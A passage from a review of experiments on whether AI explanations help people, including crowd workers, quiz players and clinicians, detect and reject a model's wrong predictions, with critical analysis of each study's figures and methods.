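Each participant had seen one of five sets of lesions, and the model's accuracy differed between sets. The set accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated people's trust was, far more than the introduction did. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed how good the predictions were, but the result doesn't show this, because they measured calibration as the distance between a person's trust and the model's performance on the set that person saw. If everyone gave a rating of 70, and the model was right 70% of the time on one set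 and 50% on another, the distances would be 0 and 20. The set would then account for all the variation in calibration, even if nobody had noticed how good the predictions were. The trust ratings themselves are better evidence, and the set accounted for only 6% of their variation.

The researchers found no sign that trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases. This is weak evidence that people can't learn, because the statistical model for tracking calibration from case to case didn't give reliable results, and participants never found out which predictions were correct. But real users of such an app would also get little feedback, at least until they saw a doctor.

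Participants hardly distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and accuracy: their ratings of the three had correlations of 0.87 to 0.93. An experimenter who asks lay people about all three may therefore get nearly the same answer to each question.

### Picking mushrooms

Many people who pick mushrooms to eat also make risky decisions they aren't qualified to make. About 30 grams of death cap can kill a person, and many edible mushrooms have poisonous lookalikes. JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes three experiments in which explanations did help people decide. Computer scientists and psychologists at Johannes Kepler University Linz, in Austria, showed participants photographs of mushrooms in an invented app called Forestly. Participants said whether each mushroom was edible and whether they would pick it.

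The app showed all users an overall edibility score and a list of likely species, each with a percentage and a note on whether it was edible. The version with explanations also showed a heat map and pictures of similar mushrooms. The predictions came from a real image classifier, and the researchers included some wrong ones.

In the first experiment, with 410 people, those who saw explanations made significantly more correct decisions. Some participants also received a short lesson on how the AI worked, which had no significant effect. The second experiment took place at an arts festival in 2021, where visitors searched an artificial forest for model mushrooms and scanned them with a tablet. Among the 328 visitors whose data were used, explanations again led to better decisions. Some of the earlier results about how much people said they trusted the app did not recur.

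The comparison with Bansal and colleagues is fair because the plain version of Forestly already showed percentages. The explanations added something beyond a form of confidence score, which LIME's highlighted words had not done in 2021. One likely reason is that the pictures gave people new evidence. Someone who doesn't know what a parasol mushroom looks like can compare her photograph with pictures of parasols. Highlighting words in a beer review gives no new facts about the beer to someone who has already read the review.

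JKU VDS Lab interprets the increase in correct decisions as more adequate trust. But if most of the app's predictions were right, people could have made more correct decisions just by accepting more of them.

In the third experiment, the team gave 501 people versions of the app with different explanations to find out which kind had helped. Pictures of similar mushrooms were the most useful overall. Many festival visitors had already said that they looked mainly at the pictures and found the heat maps hard to understand. The team also tested a new kind of heat map that linked the highlighted areas to mushroom-related concepts.

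Before the experiment, the researchers sorted the explanations into reassuring ones, in which everything seemed to make sense, and worrying ones, such as a heat map that highlighted only the background. The pictures and the new heat maps were particularly effective when a reassuring explanation came with a right prediction or a worrying one came with a wrong prediction. This suggests that explanations can help people reject mistakes as well as accept correct predictions.

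However, the researchers picked the photographs by hand from hundreds of examples and made sure to include both kinds of explanation. The benefit to someone using a real app would depend on how often its wrong predictions came with explanations that looked wrong, and we can't estimate that from a hand-picked set.

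## What makes explanations help people reject wrong predictions

Pictures of similar mushrooms helped people decide what was safe to eat, but highlighted words did not help people judge beer reviews. Researchers have proposed three reasons why so many explanations fail to expose a model's mistakes. People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent, without examining the explanation. They may examine it only if that takes little effort compared with the task itself. Or they may examine it and still not be able to tell whether the prediction is right, because the explanation lacks the information they need.

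The remedy depends on which of these accounts is correct. Designers should make people slow down if they ignore the content of explanations, and make predictions easier to check if checking takes too much effort. Neither change will help much if the explanation lacks the information people need to recognize a wrong prediction.

### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) draw on psychologists' distinction between fast thinking, which relies on habits and rules of thumb, and slow, effortful analysis. They think that users form a general impression of how good the AI is, rather than analysing each explanation, as designers usually assume they will. They also think that the mere presence of explanations can improve this impression, and cite the finding of Bansal and colleagues that people who saw explanations accepted more predictions, whether right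 or wrong.

In medicine, checklists and compulsory pauses can interrupt fast thinking before a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues adapted such measures, known as cognitive forcing, to AI advice. They showed 199 crowd workers photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each meal from a list of about ten, then pick a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both. It found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the others, it suggested replacing the ingredient with the second most carbohydrate.

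The explanation listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised and four possible replacements, with figures for how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. Some participants saw all of this at once. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first:

- They saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.
- They chose by themselves, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
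- They waited 30 seconds while the screen displayed the message "AI is processing the image".

The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them:

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient chosen, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient chosen, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's ingredient chosen, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

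When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% and more than tripled the share of right choices, though people without an AI did even better on those meals. Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy across all the meals. Since one suggestion in four was wrong, the figures imply that people under cognitive forcing chose the right ingredient in about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the explanation at once, so they probably also rejected more good advice.

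In Buçinca and colleagues' study, average trust on a five-point scale was 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without, and the wish to use the system often was 3.62 and 3.78. Neither difference was significant, so these averages give little support to the trade-off they describe, in which people like and trust the more effective designs less. People did find the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64). People who trusted the AI more also did worse when it was wrong, but that could be because trusting people follow more suggestions, right or wrong.

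Forcing lowered trust and liking more clearly among people who enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. In the half of participants who scored higher on this trait, trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and liking from 3.75 to 3.44. This group also benefited more from forcing, with overreliance falling from 77% to 57%. The other half's reduction, from 50% to 37%, was not significant.

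Everyone in this experiment who had an AI also had explanations, so the results can't show whether explanations raised people's opinion of the AI. They suggest that people had overlooked useful information. If a photograph showed rice and the AI's list of ingredients left it out, anyone who compared the two could see the mistake. Forcing may have led more people to make that comparison, or it may just have given them time to find the answer themselves.

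### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice. They argue that people weigh, perhaps unconsciously, the effort of finding the right answer against the benefit of having it. They describe this cost-benefit model in words, but simple arithmetic captures the idea. Let b be what a right answer is worth to someone, q the AI's accuracy, s the effort of solving the problem alone, and c the effort of checking the explanation. If checking always exposes a mistake, her options are worth:

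- accept the prediction: qb
- solve the problem alone: b − s
- check the explanation, and solve the problem only if the prediction is wrong: b − c − (1 − q)s

Checking is better than accepting if c is less than (1 − q)(b − s).

As an invented example, suppose that the problem is a maze, a right answer is worth 50 cents to her, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Solving an easy maze costs her 1 cent of effort and solving a hard one costs 25. Checking a path highlighted on the maze costs 1 cent in the easy maze and 2 in the hard one. Checking the same path as written directions ("left, up, right") costs 4 and 15. Her options are then worth, in cents:

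| | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Solve the maze alone | 49 | 25 |
| Check a highlighted path | 48.8 | 43 |
| Check written directions | 45.8 | 30 |

In the easy maze, a person should solve it themselves, so an explanation makes no difference. In the hard maze, they should check the AI's answer if it comes with a highlighted path and otherwise accept it, because the written directions are too tedious to be worth checking.

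Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their model on 731 crowd workers, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the path in its explanation went through a wall. Participants practised with feedback, then did the test mazes without any. Four studies measured overreliance, and some of them reused participants from earlier ones:

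| Comparison | People compared | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path or prediction only | 340 | Lower with the path in 50 × 50 mazes, but no difference in 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 mazes |
| Highlighted path or written directions | 340 | Lower with the highlighted path in 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 mazes |
| More or less obvious mistakes in the explanation | 286 | Lowest with the most obvious mistakes |
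| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer | 114 | Lower with the larger bonus |

In another study, 76 people chose between receiving 100 credits with a prediction alone and fewer credits with a prediction and an explanation. The researchers adjusted the smaller reward after each choice to find out how many credits people would give up for an explanation. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

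The results fit the model well, but the mazes favoured explanations because each explanation of a wrong answer contained a visible error. Explanations of real classifiers' wrong predictions often don't. In the version with the most obvious errors, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to zero. Only 15 people used this version, and a real system could hardly offer it, because a program that could detect that the path crossed a wall would not have suggested it.

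The arithmetic also implies that people will check less as models improve. If the AI in the invented example were right 95% of the time, checking would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 1.25 cents, so she would stop checking the highlighted path. That would be sensible if the decision affected only her. But when she is deciding about someone else, b measures what a right answer is worth to her, which may be much less than it is worth to a patient or a defendant.

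### Answers that people can verify

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They compare useful explanations to solutions of certain hard problems in computer science, which are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it may take an enormous search to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but we can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection once. A path through a maze is also easier to check than to find.

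Applied to three kinds of explanation, the argument runs as follows:

| Explanation | What a person can check | Does that settle whether the prediction is right? |
|---|---|---|
| Path through a maze | Whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall | Yes, if the path is valid |
| Highlighted word in a review | Whether the word sounds positive or negative | No, because the rest of the review may outweigh it |
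| Saliency map of a photograph | Whether the highlighted area seems relevant | No, because a model can be right for a bad reason or wrong for a good one |

Even a maze path allows only partial verification. If someone asks whether a maze has a way out and the AI proposes a path that crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but another may exist.

A saliency map could occasionally serve the same purpose as a path. If a model detects a small object that a viewer has missed, the map may show her where to look so that she can see it for herself. But if the model predicts that no object is there, a map can't confirm it.

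Highlighted text can help people reject a wrong prediction when the text contains the answer. If the question is when a treaty came into force, a sentence giving the date in a trustworthy encyclopedia settles it. But a highlighted "delicious" in a beer review isn't enough to tell whether the reviewer liked the beer overall.

On this account, whether an explanation is faithful hardly matters for a single decision. A valid path proves that the exit is right even if the AI chose the exit another way. Ribeiro and colleagues, by contrast, required explanations to be faithful. Fok and Weld restrict their claim to decisions about individual cases and accept that faithful explanations may help developers find faults in a model or judge whether it will work elsewhere.

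For evidence, they sorted 29 results from earlier experiments:

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Results | Did people and AI together beat both alone? |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but they also did so without explanations |
| Yes | 5 | Yes |

The separation is perfect, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. The tasks also differed. Four of the five successes involved answering questions and the fifth was the maze, while many of the failures involved predicting things like income or reoffending from tables of data. Comparisons between similar tasks are the most informative. For example, when people answered multiple-choice questions about long documents in a study by Parrish and colleagues, written arguments did not produce complementary performance. In a similar task by Bowman and colleagues, people achieved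 complementary performance with an interactive version of such explanations. Complementary performance is only an indirect sign that people reject wrong predictions, because it also depends on how often they accept right ones.

### Results that separate the accounts

The written maze directions are the best test so far because the three accounts predict different results. If people treat an explanation as a sign of competence, the directions should have made them accept more wrong answers than a prediction alone did. If an explanation helps whenever people can use it to verify the answer, the directions should have made them accept fewer. The directions made no difference, which is what the cost-benefit model predicts when an explanation takes too long to check. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance.

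Highlighted paths in easy mazes also let people verify predictions, but did not reduce overreliance. So an explanation that allows verification is not always useful, and the effort verification takes matters too. This is consistent with Fok and Weld's view that useful explanations make verification efficient. Effort may also explain the overload result from the apartment experiments, because a short warning removed the harm done by showing the model's weights.

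The maze experiments are weaker evidence against the idea that explanations signal competence. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from affecting their results, for example by calling the AI's answers "suggestions" and telling participants nothing about its accuracy. A list of left and right turns is also unlikely to impress anyone, whereas an articulate argument for an answer to a law-school question might. The style of explanations could lead people to accept more of an AI's answers in one task, while their content leads people to accept fewer in another.

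Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the bonus only for mazes, which people can solve if they try, so their experiment can't separate effort from verifiability. Another experiment could vary the bonus for a task where people can't verify the answer, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime next year. If overreliance is mainly a matter of effort, a large bonus should still make people reject more of the model's wrong predictions. But they may think harder without getting any better at rejecting them if the explanation gives them nothing to verify.

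### Explanations fitted to the user's trust

Language models can write an argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) used this ability to counteract people's current trust or distrust of the AI. Lay people with university degrees answered two-option school science questions, and doctors diagnosed synthetic patients from lists of symptoms. In most of the experiments, a simulated AI gave an answer and a confidence score. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

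These ratings predicted whether doctors then accepted the AI's diagnoses. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write a supporting explanation and a counter-explanation for each answer. The supporting explanation argued for the answer in three or four sentences, and the counter-explanation gave one or two reasons it might be wrong. Some participants saw a supporting explanation only if they had rated their trust below 5, while others saw a counter-explanation only if they had rated it above 8. Other groups saw explanations every time or never. Each group had 30 lay people or 20 doctors.

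Srinivasan and Thomason added the rates of overreliance and underreliance together and called the sum total inappropriate reliance. They counted only problems on which the person had first disagreed with the AI. These were the changes compared with no explanation, across the different tasks:

| | Supporting explanations, low trust | Counter-explanations, high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Total inappropriate reliance | 9–38% lower | 19–36% lower |
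| Accuracy of final decisions | 10–19% higher | 8–20% higher |

The total includes both kinds of error, so people must have done more than become more accepting or more sceptical overall. Explanations helped less when they appeared every time, and doctors' decisions became less accurate when they were always shown explanations supporting the prediction.

The pattern also held with a real language model, Llama 3.1, on the science questions. When trust was high, overreliance was 42.4% with the adaptive explanations and 56.4% without them. When trust was low, underreliance was 44.4% with them and 65.1% without. If people responded only to the presence of an explanation, counter-explanations should have increased overreliance, so people must have paid some attention to the content. Counter-explanations also give readers an argument against the AI's answer, much as ChatGPT's comments on every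 option of a law-school question did for Cohen and colleagues' students.

Participants who saw supporting explanations had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so part of the benefit may have come from slowing them down. In another experiment, a ten-second wait without an explanation also reduced overreliance among participants with high trust. Without a group that waited 15 seconds and saw no text, we can't tell how much the arguments themselves contributed.

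The comparisons also cover only moments when trust was very high or very low. Explanations may have changed which people had such moments and how often, so the groups were not strictly comparable despite random assignment. A real system would also have to estimate how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to do this from people's earlier decisions and the AI's record, but none had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting either high or low trust. The participants also learned the right answer immediately after each decision, which people seldom do in practice.

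### Explanations that cite evidence

A written explanation can also point to evidence that the reader can check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with help from 16 AI agents built on language models. On one type of question, a team gave its own answer, saw two agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer.

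In one question, the team had to name the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The agent RodeRunner used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. Another agent, Magicarp, answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. A player who followed the higher confidence score would have been wrong, but one who knew that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 could redo the arithmetic. The team kept its own answer, nitrogen.

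Teams were right 42.8% of the time before they saw the agents' answers and 81.7% afterwards. An agent picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon their own wrong answers 12% more often. A team that abandons a wrong answer for a right one is accepting good advice, so this result concerns underreliance and doesn't show that citing clues helps people reject bad advice.

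It may not show that the citations caused the change either, because Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, and they acknowledge that the agents may have written better explanations for easier questions. One of the researchers also watched recordings of the games to see why teams revised their answers, and attributed 54.8% of revisions to agreement between the agents, 35.0% to the players' own knowledge, and only 4.4% to explanations. Agreement with an agent could also mislead teams. In 31 cases, one agent repeated the team's wrong answer while the other gave the right one, and teams failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time.

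Gor and colleagues report overreliance of 1.7%, counting only cases in which a team gave up a right answer for a wrong one. In about half of all cases, teams had no answer of their own or were unsure of it. They then adopted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. The overreliance figure would be much higher if it included the wrong answers teams adopted in these cases.

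The researchers also compared 57 features of the explanations to see which predicted that an answer was right and which predicted that a team would choose it. A language model's ratings of how well an explanation showed an understanding of the question distinguished right answers from wrong ones 76% of the time, and its ratings of how coherent the reasoning was did so 72% of the time. Teams' choices depended more on superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations, which predicted their choices 70% of the time. Only one feature, how firmly the explanation rested on evidence in the question, was among the six best predictors of both right answers and teams' choices. Teams therefore had some reason to prefer explanations that cited clues, but a language model can easily add a quotation to a wrong answer.

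## Studies of clinicians

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced their argument with the example of a doctor who compares the reasons for a flu diagnosis with what she knows about the disease. Most participants in the experiments on single decisions were crowd workers or students, who had little specialist knowledge to apply. Clinicians have such knowledge, so explanations ought to help them more. Researchers have tested this mainly with vignettes, short descriptions of a patient that often include test results or images.

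### Heat maps that highlighted the wrong part of the X-ray

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI to make their models' logic as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review it. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomized experiment in *JAMA* that tested whether this kind of review would protect patients from a biased model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

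The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which researchers trained to estimate a patient's age from a chest X-ray. They presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia, so it gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted bones, which become less dense with age, rather than the lungs.

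Each clinician reviewed nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The vignettes included symptoms, laboratory results and an X-ray. According to The Hospitalist, the first two came without AI, the next six came with predictions from standard or biased models, and the last came with the opinion of a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

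| | Change in accuracy (points) | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 73% |
| Standard model | +2.9 | 76% |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | 77% |
| Biased model | −11.3 | 62% |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | 64% |

A clinician who saw that the biased model was responding to bones could have ignored it and scored about 73%. The heat maps may have helped a little, but they recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost. Healthcare Dive gives the difference as 2.3 points and describes it as not significant.

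Most of the harm came from clinicians accepting the biased models' false alarms, which lowered specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judged not to have it. In the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept a model's predictions in general. The heat maps don't seem to have had that effect, since accuracy with the biased models would then probably have fallen further. Clinicians seem instead to have overlooked, or not known how to use, evidence that the model was wrong.

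Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had chosen heat maps they considered obvious, and was surprised that clinicians still relied on the biased models. In the husky experiment, nearly everyone mentioned the snow or background after seeing explanations, but those participants had studied machine learning, and the experimenters had asked them directly how the algorithm told the animals apart. The clinicians instead had to diagnose a patient, and some may not have known that a coloured rib meant that the model had used the rib. Even those who knew could not conclude that the patient was free of pneumonia, because a model can give the correct diagnosis while relying on an irrelevant feature.

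The participants also made treatment decisions and were not specialists in reading images. The researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might have understood the explanations better.

Suppose that a hospital can't tell whether a model is standard or biased in this way, and let p be the probability that it is biased. With heat maps, using the model raises average accuracy only if

4.4(1 − p) > 9.1p,

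which means that p must be below about 33%. Without heat maps, the limit is about 20%. These limits are rough, but they show why it matters to find a biased model before clinicians use it, which Jabbour also recommended. A model that only estimates age would probably do badly at predicting pneumonia on held-out data, so ordinary testing should catch it. The experiment does not tell us whether clinicians would do better with a subtler flaw that testing had missed, but there is little reason to expect it.

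### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that shows both what evidence it found and where, whereas a heat map shows only where. The system detects characteristics that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It then lists the characteristics and outlines them on the photograph. Because the diagnosis is based on the listed characteristics, this design partly answers Rudin's objection to explaining opaque models, although the network that detects the characteristics is still opaque.

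The researchers asked 116 clinicians to diagnose photographs of melanomas and harmless moles, first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with both its diagnosis and its explanation. They measured each clinician's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of melanomas and the percentage of moles classified correctly.

| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
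|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The system's diagnosis improved clinicians' accuracy by about six points, and adding an explanation improved it by another 0.9 points, which was not significant. But explanations significantly increased clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses (by 12%) and their trust in the system (by 18%).

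The system's balanced accuracy in tests was 81%. If it correctly diagnosed 81 of every 100 lesions the clinicians saw, the agreement rates imply that they accepted about 65 of the 81 correct diagnoses without explanations and 67 with them. They accepted about 12 of the 19 wrong diagnoses without explanations and 13 with them. The increase in overreliance was not statistically significant, and the true change could range from a small fall to a rise of 11 percentage points. The experiment therefore gives no sign that explanations helped clinicians reject wrong diagnoses.

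Chanda and colleagues see the increase in trust as an advantage because clinicians may be more willing to adopt a system they trust. Following this system more often would have made the clinicians more accurate on average, since it did better in tests than they did. When the explanations appeared, clinicians could also see for the first time how confident the system was, but they trusted its uncertain predictions about as much as its confident ones, rating their trust at 6.96 and 6.95 out of 10, respectively.

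We can't attribute all of the increase in trust and confidence to the explanations, because the clinicians began seeing confidence scores at the same time. They also all went through the three phases in the same order, so they had had more practice with the task by the last phase.

A later experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had a better result. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 lesions while a device tracked their eyes. Explanations raised their balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with a standard AI, a significant gain equivalent to roughly one more correct diagnosis in every 36 lesions. Dermatologists fixed their eyes on more points when they disagreed with the AI or when a lesion was complex, which suggests these cases took more mental effort. The gain in accuracy could have come from accepting more of the AI's correct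 diagnoses, rejecting more of its wrong ones, or both.

The usual pattern is that the prediction helps clinicians more than the explanation does. In an experiment covered by the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, with an AI's predictions, and with SmoothGrad heat maps as well. It was one of only eight experiments and surveys that the review rated as having a low risk of bias. These are its results beside those of the two earlier experiments:

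| | Alone | With AI | With AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, standard model | 73% | 76% | 77% |
| Melanoma, 2024 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

The neurosurgeons' further gain of 0.8 points from heat maps was not significant either.

### Expertise and the kind of explanation

In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying instrument) gained slightly more from explanations (correlation 0.2). Clinicians who rarely used dermoscopy did best with the classifier's diagnosis alone, and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added.

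*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gaube and colleagues found the opposite in 2023. In that experiment, less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, and experts did not benefit significantly. The results may differ because explanations vary in how much knowledge they require. A phrase like "pseudopods at the lesion margin" is useful only to someone who knows what pseudopods look like and why they matter, but an outline around an abnormality might show a beginner something that an expert has already seen.

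The form of an explanation can also matter. In 2024, Prinster and colleagues compared two ways of explaining an AI's advice on chest X-rays. According to Kraft and colleagues' summary, radiologists who saw local explanations, based on features of the image in front of them, were more accurate and more receptive to the advice than those who saw global explanations, based on prototypes. The radiologists were largely unaware of this influence, so a questionnaire might not have detected it.

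Being more receptive to advice improves radiologists' accuracy whenever the advice is mostly right. To find out whether local explanations also help them reject bad advice, researchers need to look separately at cases where the AI is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues varied the quality of the advice but used only heat maps. A full test would also vary the type of explanation.

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the type of information shown with an AI's predictions made little difference to how many cases participants detected. The 121 participants diagnosed cases with a conventional clinical prediction rule and with an AI. One group also saw information about the AI's performance, another saw how much each feature contributed to its prediction, and a third saw similar examples. All three groups detected between 60% and 62% of strep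 throat cases with the AI, compared with 10% with the rule. People who saw only performance information did about as well as those who saw explanations, although the paper's title attributes the improvement to explainable AI.

Researchers can also test whether clinicians respond to an explanation's content or only to its presence. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in ten cases by shuffling the features and their contributions, without telling the physicians, so that the explanations of the suggested insulin doses were wrong. The study scored the AI's influence by combining the accuracy of the doses with the physicians' confidence. Separate results would be more informative, because confidence can rise when accuracy does not, as it did with melanoma.

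Even a faithful explanation in familiar terms may not help clinicians tell right predictions from wrong ones. According to *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, the features that contribute most to a model's correct predictions may also contribute most to its errors. A clinician would then see the same convincing reasons in both cases.

### Eight professionals scoring sleep

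The study by Kraft and colleagues was closer to clinical work than most vignette experiments. They asked eight professional sleep scorers, each with at least four years of experience in sleep diagnostics, to do their usual task on recordings from a German sleep clinic. Scorers look through hours of brain waves, breathing and other signals, and mark arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea.

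Each person scored about three hours of sleep from each of four patients. For two patients, they scored alone and then revised their work with an AI's suggestions. For the other two, they had the suggestions from the start. In each pair, the suggestions came with explanations for one patient but not for the other. The explanations included the AI's confidence over time and graphs of the signals that had influenced it most.

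On a scale from 1 to 10, the scorers rated their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4, their trust in the black box at 7.3 and their trust in the explained system at 8.8. They trusted the explained system slightly more than their own scoring, although a difference of 0.4 among eight people could easily be due to chance. All eight said they completely understood the explanations and that these helped them check the AI's suggestions.

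Whether their trust was justified depends on who decides what counts as an arousal. The scorers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. Kraft and colleagues therefore used two standards. One was a consensus of the eight scorers and the clinic's original scoring. The other was the clinic's scoring alone, the kind on which they had trained the AI. The table gives F1 scores, which here combine the share of marked events that were real with the share of real events that were marked, for the two recordings that people scored both with and without help:

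| Standard | Scorers alone | AI alone | Scorers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Clinic's scoring | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The AI was better than the scorers and improved their work by the clinic's standard, but it did not help by the consensus standard. Scorers found 84% of the arousals with the AI, compared with 69% alone, but the share of their marks that were correct fell from 51% to 44%. Kraft and colleagues conclude that, on average, the scorers could not reliably tell the AI's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones. The scorers also added more events when the AI gave explanations than when it did not.

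Kraft and colleagues nevertheless report a benefit of about 30% from explanations when people used the AI to revise their own scoring. This figure needs care because it compares adjusted scores. By the clinic's standard, people's average F1 score was 0.59 with explanations and 0.52 without. The researchers divided these scores by the AI's own scores on the same recordings, 0.66 and 0.75, and compared the resulting ratios of 0.90 and 0.69. When people had the AI from the start, their unadjusted scores were lower with explanations (0.54) than without (0.58).

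In addition, all eight people revised their scoring of one patient with explanations and of a different patient without them. If the first patient's arousals were easier for humans to recognise, or harder for the AI, the ratio would favour explanations even if they had no effect. Showing explanations to half the scorers for each patient would avoid this problem.

### A scorer who trusted the system too much

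One participant, HU-5, wrote that the AI had marked "95%" correctly, which Kraft and colleagues take as a sign of misplaced trust. If HU-5 meant that 95% of the AI's marks were real arousals, the true figure was 35% by the consensus standard and 62% by the clinic's. But HU-5 may have meant that the AI had found 95% of the arousals, and by the consensus standard it had found 96%.

HU-5's behaviour is stronger evidence. When revising the manual scoring, HU-5 mostly added events that the AI had suggested. By the consensus standard, this raised the number of correct marks from 56 to 75 and the number of false marks from 156 to 236. When the black box was available from the start, HU-5 checked only the places the black box had marked. That session took five minutes, compared with a median of 18 for this condition.

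HU-5 also had the most accurate count of arousals in that condition, because the AI happened to do well on that recording. The shortcut would have failed on a recording where the AI missed many arousals, and HU-5 would have had no way to notice. HU-5 completed this condition last, after working with the explained system. Trust that develops while reading explanations might therefore persist without them, although one person's behaviour can't establish this.

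### What vignettes leave out

Clinicians in vignette experiments can usually study an explanation for as long as they like. In Kraft and colleagues' experiment, scoring took about twice as long with explanations as with the black box (medians of 66 versus 38 minutes when revising, and 36 versus 18 when the AI helped from the start). The instructions required people to engage with the explanations, and some got faster with practice. A doctor with a full waiting room might ignore them. On Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit account, time pressure makes checking less worthwhile and overreliance more likely.

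Decisions made in vignettes also have no consequences for a patient or the clinician's career. A clinician who could lose a lawsuit might examine a prediction more carefully, or might follow it because overriding it would be harder to defend. The effect probably depends on who is responsible for the model's errors. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, recommends deciding before deployment whether the vendor, the institution or the clinician is accountable.

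Rank can also affect whether clinicians question an AI. In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried about AI that is wrong but sounds certain. One consultant surgeon said that junior doctors' mistakes are usually noticeable, for example because they sound uncertain, but that a junior doctor might not feel able to question a confident AI. These were opinions about AI, not observations of what junior doctors do. Someone who answers an online survey alone doesn't have to consider rank.

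Most experiments are too short for people to learn the patterns in a model's predictions. Participants in Jabbour and colleagues' study saw six patients with AI predictions. After several months with the same model, a doctor might notice that it predicts pneumonia for nearly everyone over 80. She might also stop checking, as HU-5 did after a few hours.

Learning requires feedback, and clinical feedback is often late or incomplete. A biopsy can show that a suspicious lesion was harmless, but dermatologists don't usually remove lesions that they and the AI consider harmless, so a missed melanoma may go undetected for a long time. Outcomes can also be misleading, as with the pneumonia patients with asthma, who survived because of the intensive care they received.

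Observing clinicians in routine care would address many of these gaps, but researchers seldom do it. Kraft and colleagues cite estimates that only about 5% of evaluations of explainable AI involve the intended users doing real tasks. Their own participants worked remotely, usually from home, while a moderator watched by screen share. People may check more carefully than usual when they know a researcher is watching, so HU-5's shortcut is more striking.

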